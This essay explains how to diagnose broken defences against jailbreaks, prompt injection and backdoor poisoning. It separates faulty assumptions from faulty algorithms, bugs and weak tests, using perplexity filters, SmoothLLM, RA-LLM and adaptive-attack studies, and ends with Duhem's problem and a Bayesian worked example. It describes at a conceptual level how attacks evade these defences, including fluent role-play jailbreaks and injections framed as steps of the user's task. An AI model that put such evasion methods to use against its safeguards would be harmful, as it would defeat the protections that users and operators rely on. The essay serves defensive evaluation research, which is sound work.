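# Diagnosing a broken defence: faults in the algorithm and faults in the behavioural assumption behind it

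## Defences, attacks and the five things that can fail

In computer security and machine learning, a defence is a method for stopping a stated class of attacks on a system. Examples include spam filters and the safety layers around chatbots. A defence usually combines a procedure that looks for some feature in the input with an assumption that attacks have that feature and ordinary use does not. When an attack gets through, the fault may lie in the procedure, the assumption or something else, and the attack's success rarely shows which.

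In an invented example, a company runs a public chatbot. Its engineers notice that the messages people use to trick it often look like gibberish, with stray punctuation and words in no sensible order, so they write a filter. The filter gives every incoming message an oddness score from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 70. Before launch, the engineers collect 500 attack messages from the internet, and the filter blocks every one. A month later, somebody gets a forbidden answer out of the chatbot.

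A behavioural assumption is a claim about attackers or the system that explains why a defence's procedure should work. The filter's assumption is that attacks look odd and ordinary messages don't. Its algorithm is the specified procedure, which scores each message, compares the score with 70, and blocks the message or lets it pass. The implementation is the code and settings that carry out the algorithm. The threat model describes the goals, knowledge and powers of the attackers the filter should stop. Here they are members of the public who can type anything into the chat window, know how the filter works, and want answers the chatbot should refuse.

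### Five ways past the filter

The attacker may lie outside the threat model. A break is an attack within the threat model that succeeds although the designers claimed to stop it. Suppose the culprit was an employee who had the administrator's password and switched the filter off. The engineers never claimed to stop employees, so this is not a break. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the same rule to attack research in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. If designers claim that an image classifier withstands changes up to a certain size on one measure of distance, then an attack that is small on some other measure is useful to know about but "is not a break of the defense". The company still has a problem, because its threat model left out the attacker it faced.

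The behavioural assumption may be false. For example, a filter may rely on attacks looking unusual, but an attacker can wrap the request in a polite, grammatical short story. The filter correctly scores the story as ordinary text, since a human reader would find nothing odd in it either.

The algorithm may be poor even when the assumption behind it holds. Suppose the message contains a burst of gibberish that any reader would spot, but the filter misses it because it averages oddness over the whole message, which includes pages of plain prose.

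The implementation may have a bug. For example, the specification might call for scoring the whole message, while the code reads only the first thousand characters. Bugs can also make a defence look better than it is. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the apparent strength of SABRE, a defence accepted at the security conference IEEE S&P, to a bug in the evaluation code. Fixing one line cut SABRE's robust accuracy (the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack) to 0%. SABRE's designers then changed the defence, and Carlini found a second bug in the changed version.

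The original test may have been too weak to reveal a fault in the filter. All 500 of the company's test messages were gibberish, because the engineers looked for the kind of message they had already noticed. A perfect score on them is evidence only about how the filter handles gibberish. A weak test would explain why the company trusted the filter but not why attacks got through, so the filter must also have another fault.

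### What the diagnosis decides

The invented filter has a real counterpart, the perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Gibberish scores far higher than prose.

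*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested such filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. GCG, the best-known automated attack of the time, searches for a string of tokens to add to a request, and the string it finds is usually nonsense. The assumption therefore had a real basis, and Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

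The 2023 experiments also show that a better algorithm can improve a defence whose assumption is sound. When the attack search also aimed for low perplexity, its strings almost always got past a filter that scored the perplexity of the whole text. Only 20% got past a version that scored the text in short windows and flagged it if any window's perplexity was too high. The new procedure recovered most of the lost detections without changing the assumption.

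Filters that look for odd text stop working once attacks read like ordinary messages. Pratap and colleagues ran 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, most of them already in public circulation, on six open-weight models. They tested a perplexity filter that already used a sliding window, at five thresholds. It never fired in 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The records repeat the same 100 prompts across models and thresholds, so the result rests on fewer independent cases than the total suggests. The attacks had perplexity at or below that of ordinary messages, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also block most ordinary traffic.

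Other tests showed the same split. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), the perplexity filter did best of the compared defences against GCG but failed completely against PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes readable prompts to persuade another. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that the filter worked extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones. It also warns that the other half of the assumption, that innocent messages have low perplexity, can fail. Code, web addresses and mathematics have high perplexity too, so a filter may well block innocent messages that contain them.

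The right fix depends on which part of the defence failed. If a company's oddness score is poor, it can replace the score and keep the rest of its design. But if its attackers write normal prose, the defence will keep failing however often the company replaces the score, because each new score measures a feature that the attacks don't have. A team can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a good idea because it took a bug for a false assumption.

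The verdict also depends on what the defence is claimed to do. Pratap and colleagues call their result a deployment failure rather than a design failure, because the designers of the perplexity filter had said that it does not work on prompts written by people. That seems fair to the designers. But for an operator who installs the filter to stop jailbreaks in general, those 346 successful attacks are breaks and the assumption is false.

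This is why Carlini and colleagues emphasise the threat model. Without one, they argue, most claims made for a defence are either impossible or trivial to falsify. "The filter keeps our chatbot safe" is both, because its owner can dismiss any attack as one that doesn't count, and a critic can refute it by pointing to an employee who has the password. An experiment could contradict a more specific claim, such as "of the people who know the scoring rule and have an hour to try, fewer than one in a hundred will get a forbidden answer".

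### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Much of the early evidence on broken defences comes from image classifiers and concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Carlini and colleagues give the usual formal definition. Given a natural input $x$, a distance measure $\mathcal{D}$ and a small number $\epsilon$, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the classifier mislabels $x'$. For images, a common rule is that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The definition assumes that a change this small never alters what the picture shows, but it lets a computer check whether an attack succeeded.

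Attacks on language models have no such yardstick, and they come in two forms. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intentions of the model's designer. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by hiding instructions in data that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email whose hidden text tells an assistant to forward private messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim.

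Prompt injection is hard to stop because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token from all the text so far. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, which gives programmers a cure for SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Because language models lack this separation, David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. This matters to any diagnosis because many defences assume that training or special markings can get a model to treat some text as mere data. David C's post also warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

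### Attackers who know the defence

The invented filter's threat model allows attackers to know how the filter works. This is standard practice in security and follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to assume that the adversary knows the design. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. The filter's threshold of 70 would fail the second condition, since anyone can send a series of messages and see which ones the filter blocks.

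An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) illustrates the difference between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on AI agents that browse the web. The non-adaptive attacker shows every agent the same fixed pop-up, whatever the defence. The adaptive attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the page after each.

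Defensive distillation was a way of training image classifiers that cut the success rate of a standard attack to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the attack failed because the training had inflated the network's internal scores, from an average size of 5.8 to 482, and the attack's method of choosing pixels went wrong at that scale. They modified the attack to scale the scores back down, made two other minor changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. The same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended network. The 0.45% figure was therefore the result of a problem with one attack, and was not evidence that the classifier had become harder to fool.

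Nine years later Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For one defence, the attack success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with theirs. Unlike the original attackers, however, theirs adapted to the defence and had far more computing power. Their attack on MELON, which runs the model a second time with a dummy task and compares the results, partly separates the effects of these two differences. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no explicit knowledge of the defence, so most of its success there came from persistent search, and full knowledge raised the rate to 95%.

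When less effort goes into adaptive attacks, the gap between their success rate and that of fixed attacks is smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average attack success rate across defences on one small model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another model the gap was 11.5 points. A defence can also look sound until the last stage of testing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) put a defence that rewrites suspicious tool outputs through three stages of attack, and only the final stage, in which the attacker adapted to the defence, had more than trivial success. A test against attackers who don't know about the defence is worth running because it can rule a defence out, but passing it is weak evidence that the defence works.

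### What an attack success rate counts

All these percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. What counts as one attempt varies between studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers usually report the share of goals met, but some allow one try per goal while others allow hundreds. If a single try works with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1% and $K$ at 392, that is about 98%. The 392 comes from a real comparison, in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 responses per goal and another scored 31% with one response per goal.

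Anthropic avoids the ambiguity by reporting results for several attempt counts. On a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1% of cases after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. These rates are very low, but they come from a fixed set of attacks that people had written against other models. They don't show how the model would fare against someone who tailored each of fifteen attempts to it.

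Researchers also have to judge whether an attack succeeded, and for language models they usually use another model to do this. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of these automated judges with human labels. On one dataset, the best judge wrongly counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes, so a defence that stopped every attack in a similar sample would still show an attack success rate of about 6%. On a harder dataset without outright refusals, about a third of the attacks that one widely used judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels.

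## Telling the behavioural assumption apart from the algorithm

The claim behind a defence is that attacks fail if the attacker stays within the threat model, the behavioural assumption holds, the algorithm is sound and the code implements it faithfully. "Sound" means that the algorithm would stop attacks if the assumption were true. The quality of the testing is not a condition, because tests only give evidence about whether the conditions hold. If an attack within the threat model succeeds, at least one of the other three conditions is false.

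Few defences stop every attempt, so the "then" clause usually needs a probability. Ganesh, Banescu and Ochoa (2015), in *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems*, wrote out such a claim for defences that scramble part of a running program with a secret random key. Let $p$ be the program, $d$ the defence, $n$ a measure of the key's length, and $p'$ a malicious program that the attacker $\mathcal{A}_e$ would like to run inside $p$. The defence resists this attacker if, for every $p$ in a stated class of programs and every $p'$ in a stated set of malicious ones,

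$$\Pr[E(p+d,\, p',\, \mathcal{A}_e)] \le \epsilon(n),$$

where $E$ is the event that $p'$ ends up running, and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than any power of $1/n$. The subscript $e$ stands for the attacker's method of building malicious input. Ganesh and colleagues think a proof is practically impossible if that method is left completely open, because new techniques so easily invalidate a defender's assumptions.

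The main example is instruction set randomisation, which encodes a program's machine instructions with a secret key and decodes each one just before it runs. The processor also decodes any code an attacker injects, which turns it into junk. On a 32-bit ARM processor, the chance that the first injected instruction decodes to a valid one is at most $2^{-25}$, about one in 34 million, provided the key is random and hasn't leaked. This bound rests on the behavioural assumption that attackers inject code, so it doesn't cover those who instead string together instructions already in the program. Other attackers guess the key over many crashes, which works if the system restarts with the same key each time. That is a fault in the algorithm, and choosing a new key after every crash removes it.

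### SmoothLLM: the vote and the fragile suffix

The same parts are easy to separate in *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an early defence against jailbreaks. It started from an observation about GCG, the automated attack that adds a nonsense suffix to a forbidden request. The suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna, an open model, but some ways of changing a tenth of a suffix's characters cut the success rate to below 1%.

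SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the incoming prompt, changes a random $q$ per cent of the characters in each, and runs every copy through the model. An automated judge marks each answer as jailbroken or harmless. If more than half are jailbroken, SmoothLLM returns one of the jailbroken answers at random; otherwise, including in a tie, it returns one of the harmless answers at random.

The behavioural assumption is that attacks are fragile, and Robey and colleagues give it an exact form. Write the prompt as a request $G$ followed by a suffix $S$ that makes the attack work. The suffix is $k$-unstable if, for every altered suffix $S'$ of the same length,

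$$\mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}([G;S'])) = 0 \iff d_H(S,S') \ge k.$$

Here $\mathrm{JB}$ is 1 for a jailbroken answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $d_H$ counts the positions at which the two suffixes differ. In words, the attack works if fewer than $k$ characters have changed and fails otherwise.

Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack. The copies are independent, so the number $j$ of harmless answers follows a binomial distribution, and the defence succeeds with probability

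$$\Pr[j \ge N/2] = \sum_{N/2 \,\le\, j \,\le\, N} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}.$$

| Chance α that one altered copy defeats the attack | Success with 10 copies | Success with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | practically 0% |

The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy, so extra copies help if $\alpha$ is above one half and do harm if it is below. If an engineer sees SmoothLLM fail at $\alpha = 0.4$ and raises $N$ from 10 to 100, the model has to run ten times as often and the defence's success rate falls from 37% to about 3%. $N$ is part of the algorithm, and the engineer can set it to anything. Learning $\alpha$ requires measuring the model's behaviour, by running altered attacks through it and counting how many still work.

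The separation isn't perfect, because $\alpha$ also depends on how many characters the algorithm changes. The assumption of $k$-instability makes it possible to pull the two apart. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, and the algorithm picks $M = \lfloor qm \rfloor$ positions to change. The chance that exactly $i$ of these fall in the suffix is

$$\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\bigg/\binom{m}{M},$$

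and $\alpha$ is the chance that at least $k$ do, less a small correction because a random replacement sometimes matches the original character. (Robey and colleagues print $\binom{M}{i}$ as the first factor. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, have the correct count. The slip is in the analysis, so it tells us nothing about the procedure or about how fragile the suffixes are.) With a 240-character prompt, a 100-character suffix and $q$ at 10%, the algorithm picks 24 positions. If $k$ is 6, $\alpha$ comes to about 0.98 and ten copies are plenty. If $k$ is 25, $\alpha$ is zero and no number of copies will help.

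Raising $q$ to 100% would stop every attack, but it would also turn every innocent question into noise. The defence therefore also assumes that ordinary prompts still work after the edits that break attacks. This was only roughly true in 2023. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed in one contiguous block, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

A low measured $\alpha$ can also come from the judge, which is part of the algorithm. At $q = 20\%$, Llama 2 often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. The judge searched answers for stock refusal phrases, found none, and counted these replies as jailbreaks.

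Kumarappan and Mehrotra revised the assumption and left the algorithm alone. They found that strict $k$-instability rarely holds. As more characters change, the attack success rate decays roughly exponentially, and in one of their fitted curves it levels off at about 4%. They therefore assume only that a suffix is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable:

$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}(Q)) = 1 \mid d_H(S,S') \ge k\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

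where $Q$ is a randomly altered prompt and $S'$ is its suffix. Once $k$ characters have changed, the attack may still work, but with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This multiplies the lower bound on $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. In the 240-character example with $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.93, and a vote of ten still succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. The vote formula stays the same, and nobody has to touch the code.

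### Three strengths of assumption

"Attacks are fragile" can mean three things. The average claim is that known attacks usually fail after a few edits. The universal claim is that every attack the threat model permits will fail after a few edits. The claim under optimisation is that an attacker who knows the defence, and spends a stated amount of effort looking for an attack that survives the edits, won't find one. A defender facing real opponents usually needs this last claim.

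If the universal claim is true, so is the claim under optimisation, because nobody can find an attack that doesn't exist. The reverse doesn't follow, since exceptions may exist that take too long to find. Much of practical security relies on attacks being that hard to find, but Nasr and colleagues point out that the search has to require an enormous amount of computation. They wouldn't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours. The average claim doesn't support either of the stronger claims.

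Even with no adaptive attacker, the vote's reliability depends on how success is spread across attacks, which an average doesn't show. Suppose altered attacks still work 5% of the time. If every attack has a 5% chance of working on each copy, a vote over ten copies lets through about three attacks in a million. If instead one attack in twenty always survives the edits and the rest always fail, the average is still 5%, but the vote lets through one attack in twenty however many copies it uses. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend estimating $\varepsilon$ from measured attack success rates, but an average rate can't distinguish these cases.

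An attacker makes the problem worse by searching for the exceptions instead of sampling inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

In backdoor attacks on image classifiers, the average claim held firmly and then failed. The attacker adds altered images to the victim's training data. These images carry a trigger, such as a small patch, and the trained classifier then assigns any image with the trigger to a target class the attacker chose. Several defences assume latent separability, meaning that the altered and clean images within the target class form separate clusters in the network's internal representation. If so, the defender can find the cluster of altered images and delete it.

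In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested six existing attacks and found that altered and clean images formed clearly separate clusters in the model's latent space every time. SPECTRE, the strongest defence that relies on this separation, removed at least 96% of the altered images for every attack. Qi and colleagues then built two attacks meant to blur the clusters. SPECTRE removed 7% of the altered images for one and none for the other, and after retraining on the cleaned data, the triggers still worked 69% and 95% of the time, respectively.

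A designer can easily mistake the average claim for the claim under optimisation, because evidence such as six attacks out of six, or a fall from 98% to below 1%, looks strong. But the people who made those attacks had little reason to avoid the property in question. GCG's search rewards a suffix for working exactly as written, not for surviving edits, so fragility may well be a by-product of the search. A defence that penalises fragile attacks gives attackers a reason to look for ones that survive edits.

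Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection, both of which assume that injections work by distracting the model from the user's task. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One of its successful injections presented the malicious action as something the model had to do first in order to complete the user's task. Reminding the model of the task doesn't stop that injection, because the model carries out the malicious action as part of the task.

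Robey and colleagues did try an adaptive attack. GCG uses gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, but SmoothLLM's random edits and vote have no usable gradient. So they attacked a smoother stand-in that alters tokens instead of characters, and the resulting suffixes did no better against SmoothLLM than ordinary ones. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports similar trouble attacking its own defence, RA-LLM, which deletes random tokens. The gradient search did not converge, and two other automated attacks had a 0% success rate, which the paper attributes to the fixed refusal message giving the search nothing to follow.

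Such failures might mean that sturdy attacks are rare, or only that the search was poor. Carlini and colleagues warn about defences that spoil the gradients an attack follows, because these defences can stop the search without removing any working attacks. People who write jailbreaks by hand don't use gradients, so these experiments are weak evidence for the claim under optimisation.

### Hard cases

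In a fluent role-play prompt, someone asks for forbidden information inside a well-written story. The prompt has no suffix, and the story stays clear when a few letters are changed. Pratap and colleagues predicted that $\alpha$ would fall towards zero for such prompts, and their 2026 measurements broadly agree. Does this refute SmoothLLM, or is the attack outside its scope?

A role-play prompt that gets past SmoothLLM does not contradict the mathematical guarantee, which covers only $k$-unstable suffixes. But Robey and colleagues also called the defence "applicable to any jailbreaking algorithm" and tested it on PAIR, whose prompts are readable. PAIR's success rate fell from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5 but only from 82% to 47% on Vicuna. *SmoothLLM* still lists PAIR in the abstract of its journal version and claims "improved robustness". One successful role-play prompt is compatible with that claim,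 but it would be refuted if fluent jailbreaks as a class succeeded at least as often against the defended model as against the undefended one.

Claims about what attacks will look like belong in the behavioural assumption, not the threat model. If a designer limited the threat model to attackers whose prompts are $k$-unstable, nothing could ever count as a break, because any prompt that survived the edits would fall outside the threat model. The defence's claim would also be useless to anyone deciding whether to install it. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's threat model, attackers can't see the random choices behind each set of edits. That is a fair limit on attackers' knowledge, and Carlini and colleagues accept freshly drawn randomness as a legitimate secret.

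We can't infer the value of $\alpha$ from fluency either. Cao and colleagues combined each of five popular handwritten jailbreaks with 30 harmful questions. RA-LLM, which deletes 30% of the tokens in each copy, cut their success rate from 82% to 8% on GPT-3.5. Fluent prompts were evidently fragile on that model when that many tokens were deleted. We would need to measure whether they are also fragile under lighter edits on a newer model.

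A team that trains a classifier to tell attacks from ordinary prompts is relying on an assumption, even if it never writes down why the classifier should work. Nasr and colleagues state the premise behind defences that train on known attacks, which is that training on a varied set will generalise to attacks the model hasn't seen. Their results count against the premise, as none of the three such defences they tested withstood their attacks. But the premise is too general to help with a diagnosis, because it doesn't identify which feature of the attacks the classifier learned to detect, and a new attack may succeed because it lacks that feature.

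Pratap and colleagues reconstruct unstated assumptions from the designers' explanation of the method. Before looking at the data, they predict what the results should look like if an assumption is false. This works best when the method has few inputs. For example, one published perplexity detector adds a trained classifier that takes just a prompt's perplexity and length, so it can only have learned patterns in those two numbers. An auditor has much less basis for reconstructing the assumption behind a neural network that reads the whole text. The designers can also deny having made the reconstructed assumption, which they can't do with a condition printed in their own theorem.

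Sometimes the assumption can't be stated until somebody completes the algorithm. Pratap and colleagues examined a monitor that watches a conversation turn by turn and halts it if it looks harmful. Its designers hadn't specified how evidence from separate turns should add up. Pratap and colleagues chose a standard rule,

$$G_i = \max(0,\, G_{i-1} + \ell_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ scores how much more typical turn $i$ is of an attack than of an innocent conversation. The monitor halts when the total $G_i$ reaches a threshold. The theory behind this rule requires $\ell_i$ to average below zero in innocent conversations and above zero once an attack begins, and anyone can check that. If the check fails, though, the designers may reasonably reply that a different rule would have needed something else.

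SmoothLLM relies on the model's refusals, but its edits affect those refusals as well as the attacks. In the 2026 tests, the attack success rate on one model, Phi-4, rose from 24% to 38% when SmoothLLM was used. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupts the kind of text the model learned to refuse. They haven't tested this explanation, and the rise is the largest of 30 comparisons, so some of it could be chance.

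The possibility that the edits could make a refused prompt succeed is enough to show a gap in the assumption as Robey and colleagues wrote it. By definition, $k$-instability covers only suffixes that already work, but prompts that the bare model would have refused must also keep failing after the edits for SmoothLLM to work. A behavioural assumption therefore has to describe the system with the defence switched on. It also has to describe attackers who know about the defence, since they may behave differently.

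### Is the boundary only a matter of description?

A sceptic can object that the line between assumption and algorithm depends on how the assumption is worded. If SmoothLLM's assumption is that at least half of ten copies of an attack prompt, each with 10% of its characters changed, will fail to jailbreak the model, then the algorithm can never be at fault, because the assumption includes its whole procedure. If the assumption is only that attacks differ from ordinary prompts in some way, then nearly every failure is the algorithm's fault.

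We can separate the behavioural assumption from the algorithm by asking which claims a rival algorithm would also need. RA-LLM, for example, makes 20 altered copies of the prompt and refuses it if the model refuses more than 20% of them, or at least five. If $\alpha$, the probability that an attack fails on an altered copy, were 0.4 for both defences, RA-LLM would stop 95% of attacks and SmoothLLM's vote of ten would stop 37%. (In practice $\alpha$ would differ, since deleting tokens and changing characters do different damage.) So the claim that attacks fail on most altered copies is a requirement of SmoothLLM's voting rule, which RA-LLM doesn't share.

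SmoothLLM and RA-LLM both need random edits to spoil attacks more often than they spoil innocent prompts. Let $\beta$ be the chance that the model refuses an altered copy of an innocent prompt, and $\alpha$ the same chance for an attack. $\beta$ isn't zero. Cao and colleagues note that "Do you like apples?" may confuse a model once a word is missing, so they don't refuse a prompt over a single failed copy. With $\beta$ at 0.05, RA-LLM's rule would wrongly refuse about 0.3% of innocent prompts. Given enough copies, any cut-off between $\beta$ and $\alpha$ for the share of copies refused separates attacks from innocent prompts almost perfectly. With $\alpha$ at 0.4 and 100 copies, a 20% cut-off would stop over 99.9% of attacks, while SmoothLLM's majority vote would stop 3%. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\beta$, no cut-off will work, because the edits spoil innocent prompts at least as often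 as attacks.

Robey and colleagues themselves tried a different cut-off, in a variant where the jailbroken side wins the vote only if every copy is jailbroken. With ten copies, the defender would win 99.4% of the time at $\alpha = 0.4$, and 65% of the time even at $\alpha = 0.1$. As printed, however, the variant then answers the original, unaltered prompt, so a working attack would still produce a jailbroken answer. The low attack success rates they report suggest that their code differed from the printed version.

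Qi and colleagues' backdoor experiments apply the same test to four real algorithms that all assume latent separability. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each algorithm removed. Blend and ISSBA are existing attacks, and the last two columns show the attacks designed to blur the clusters.

| Defence | Blend | ISSBA | Adaptive Blend | Adaptive Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 53.8 | 63.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
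| Activation Clustering | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCAn | 0.0 | 91.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 96.4 | 100.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

Activation Clustering removed none of the Blend images, but SPECTRE removed nearly all of them. The altered images could therefore be separated from the clean ones, and Activation Clustering missed them because of a fault in its algorithm. All four defences did badly on the adaptive attacks. This points to a fault in their shared assumption that altered and clean images form separate clusters, but doesn't prove it. Qi and colleagues' measure of separation fell from at least 0.26 to about 0.1, yet some difference remained when they drew the best boundary with full knowledge of which images were altered. A better algorithm might be able to use that difference.

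The sceptic is still partly right, because there is no single correct boundary between assumption and algorithm. It depends on which rival defences are compared. Algorithms that change characters all assume that changed characters spoil attacks. If the comparison includes RA-LLM, the shared assumption is the broader claim that random edits spoil attacks. A perplexity filter doesn't assume that attacks are fragile, so if the comparison includes every filter that reads the prompt, the shared assumption is only that attacks are recognisable somehow. But once the rivals are chosen, which claims they all need is a matter of fact, and an engineer can use those claims to judge what a replacement could achieve. If attacks get through at $\alpha = 0.4$ while the edits rarely damage innocent prompts, moving the cut-off should fix the defence. If the edits damage attacks and innocent prompts equally,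 the engineer needs a defence that doesn't depend on fragility.

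## What one successful attack shows, and what ten show

Write $B$ for the condition that a defence's behavioural assumption is true, $S$ for the soundness of its algorithm and $C$ for the faithfulness of its code. A break shows that at least one of the three is false:

$$\big[(B \wedge S \wedge C) \Rightarrow \text{no break}\big] \ \text{ and a break} \ \Longrightarrow \ \neg B \,\vee\, \neg S \,\vee\, \neg C.$$

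One successful attack shows that at least one of the three conditions is false, but not which one, so an engineer can always keep a preferred condition by rejecting another. If the claim allows for a small failure rate, the attack only makes it probable that a condition is false, since all three might hold and the attacker might have been lucky.

### Duhem's problem

Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science active around 1900. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem starts from the fact that a physicist never derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone, but also uses other theories, including those that explain how the instruments work.

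One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with assumptions about how water and air attract and repel the projectiles, the theory implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem thought it rash to conclude that light isn't made of projectiles, because the mistake could have been in the assumptions about attraction and repulsion. The experiment shows that the group of propositions contains an error, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

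No simple rule for assigning blame works every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases from astronomy. When Newton's mechanics mispredicted the orbit of Uranus, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the belief that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. A designer who responds to a break by adjusting a threshold and keeping the idea behind the defence reasons as Adams and Leverrier did. The break alone doesn't show whether the threshold is at fault or, as with Mercury, the underlying idea is.

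Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the illness from symptoms that affect the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take the watch apart and examine each wheel. The engineer of a broken defence is somewhere between the two. She can read the code and run the scoring procedure by itself on inputs she chooses. The behavioural assumption is harder to test in isolation because it concerns attackers and models outside her software, but she can often measure how well it holds. I think this makes Duhem's problem milder in security than in physics, provided somebody does the extra work. *Duhem's problem revisited* (2020), a survey of philosophers' answers, reaches the compatible conclusion that logic alone cannot solve the problem, and that everyone who offers a solution has added further information to decide what to blame.

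### One break, in numbers

One kind of further information is how likely each condition was before the attack. We can then use Bayes's theorem to revise those probabilities. We list the possible situations, multiply the prior probability of each by the probability of what happened given that situation, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a team gives its behavioural assumption a 0.7 chance of being true and its algorithm an independent 0.6 chance of being sound, counting bugs in the code as faults in the algorithm. A determined attacker has a 0.05 chance of finding a break if both conditions hold, and a 0.95 chance otherwise. Now suppose the attacker finds a break.

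| Situation | Probability before | Chance of a break | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption true, algorithm sound | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.037 |
| Assumption true, algorithm faulty | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.266 | 0.465 |
| Assumption false, algorithm sound | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.171 | 0.299 |
| Assumption false, algorithm faulty | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.114 | 0.199 |

The probability that the assumption is true is now about 0.50 (the sum of the top two rows), and the probability that the algorithm is sound is about 0.34. The break has nearly ruled out that both hold, but it has lowered the probability of each one separately by much less.

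The break also makes the two conditions dependent on each other, which they weren't before. If the team audits the algorithm and concludes that it is sound, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability that the assumption holds falls from 0.50 to 0.11. If the audit finds a fault, the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability returns to 0.70, its value before the attack, because the fault accounts for the break. Finding a fault therefore removes the break's evidence against the assumption but adds no evidence that the assumption is right.

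### Ten breaks, with separate faults or a shared one

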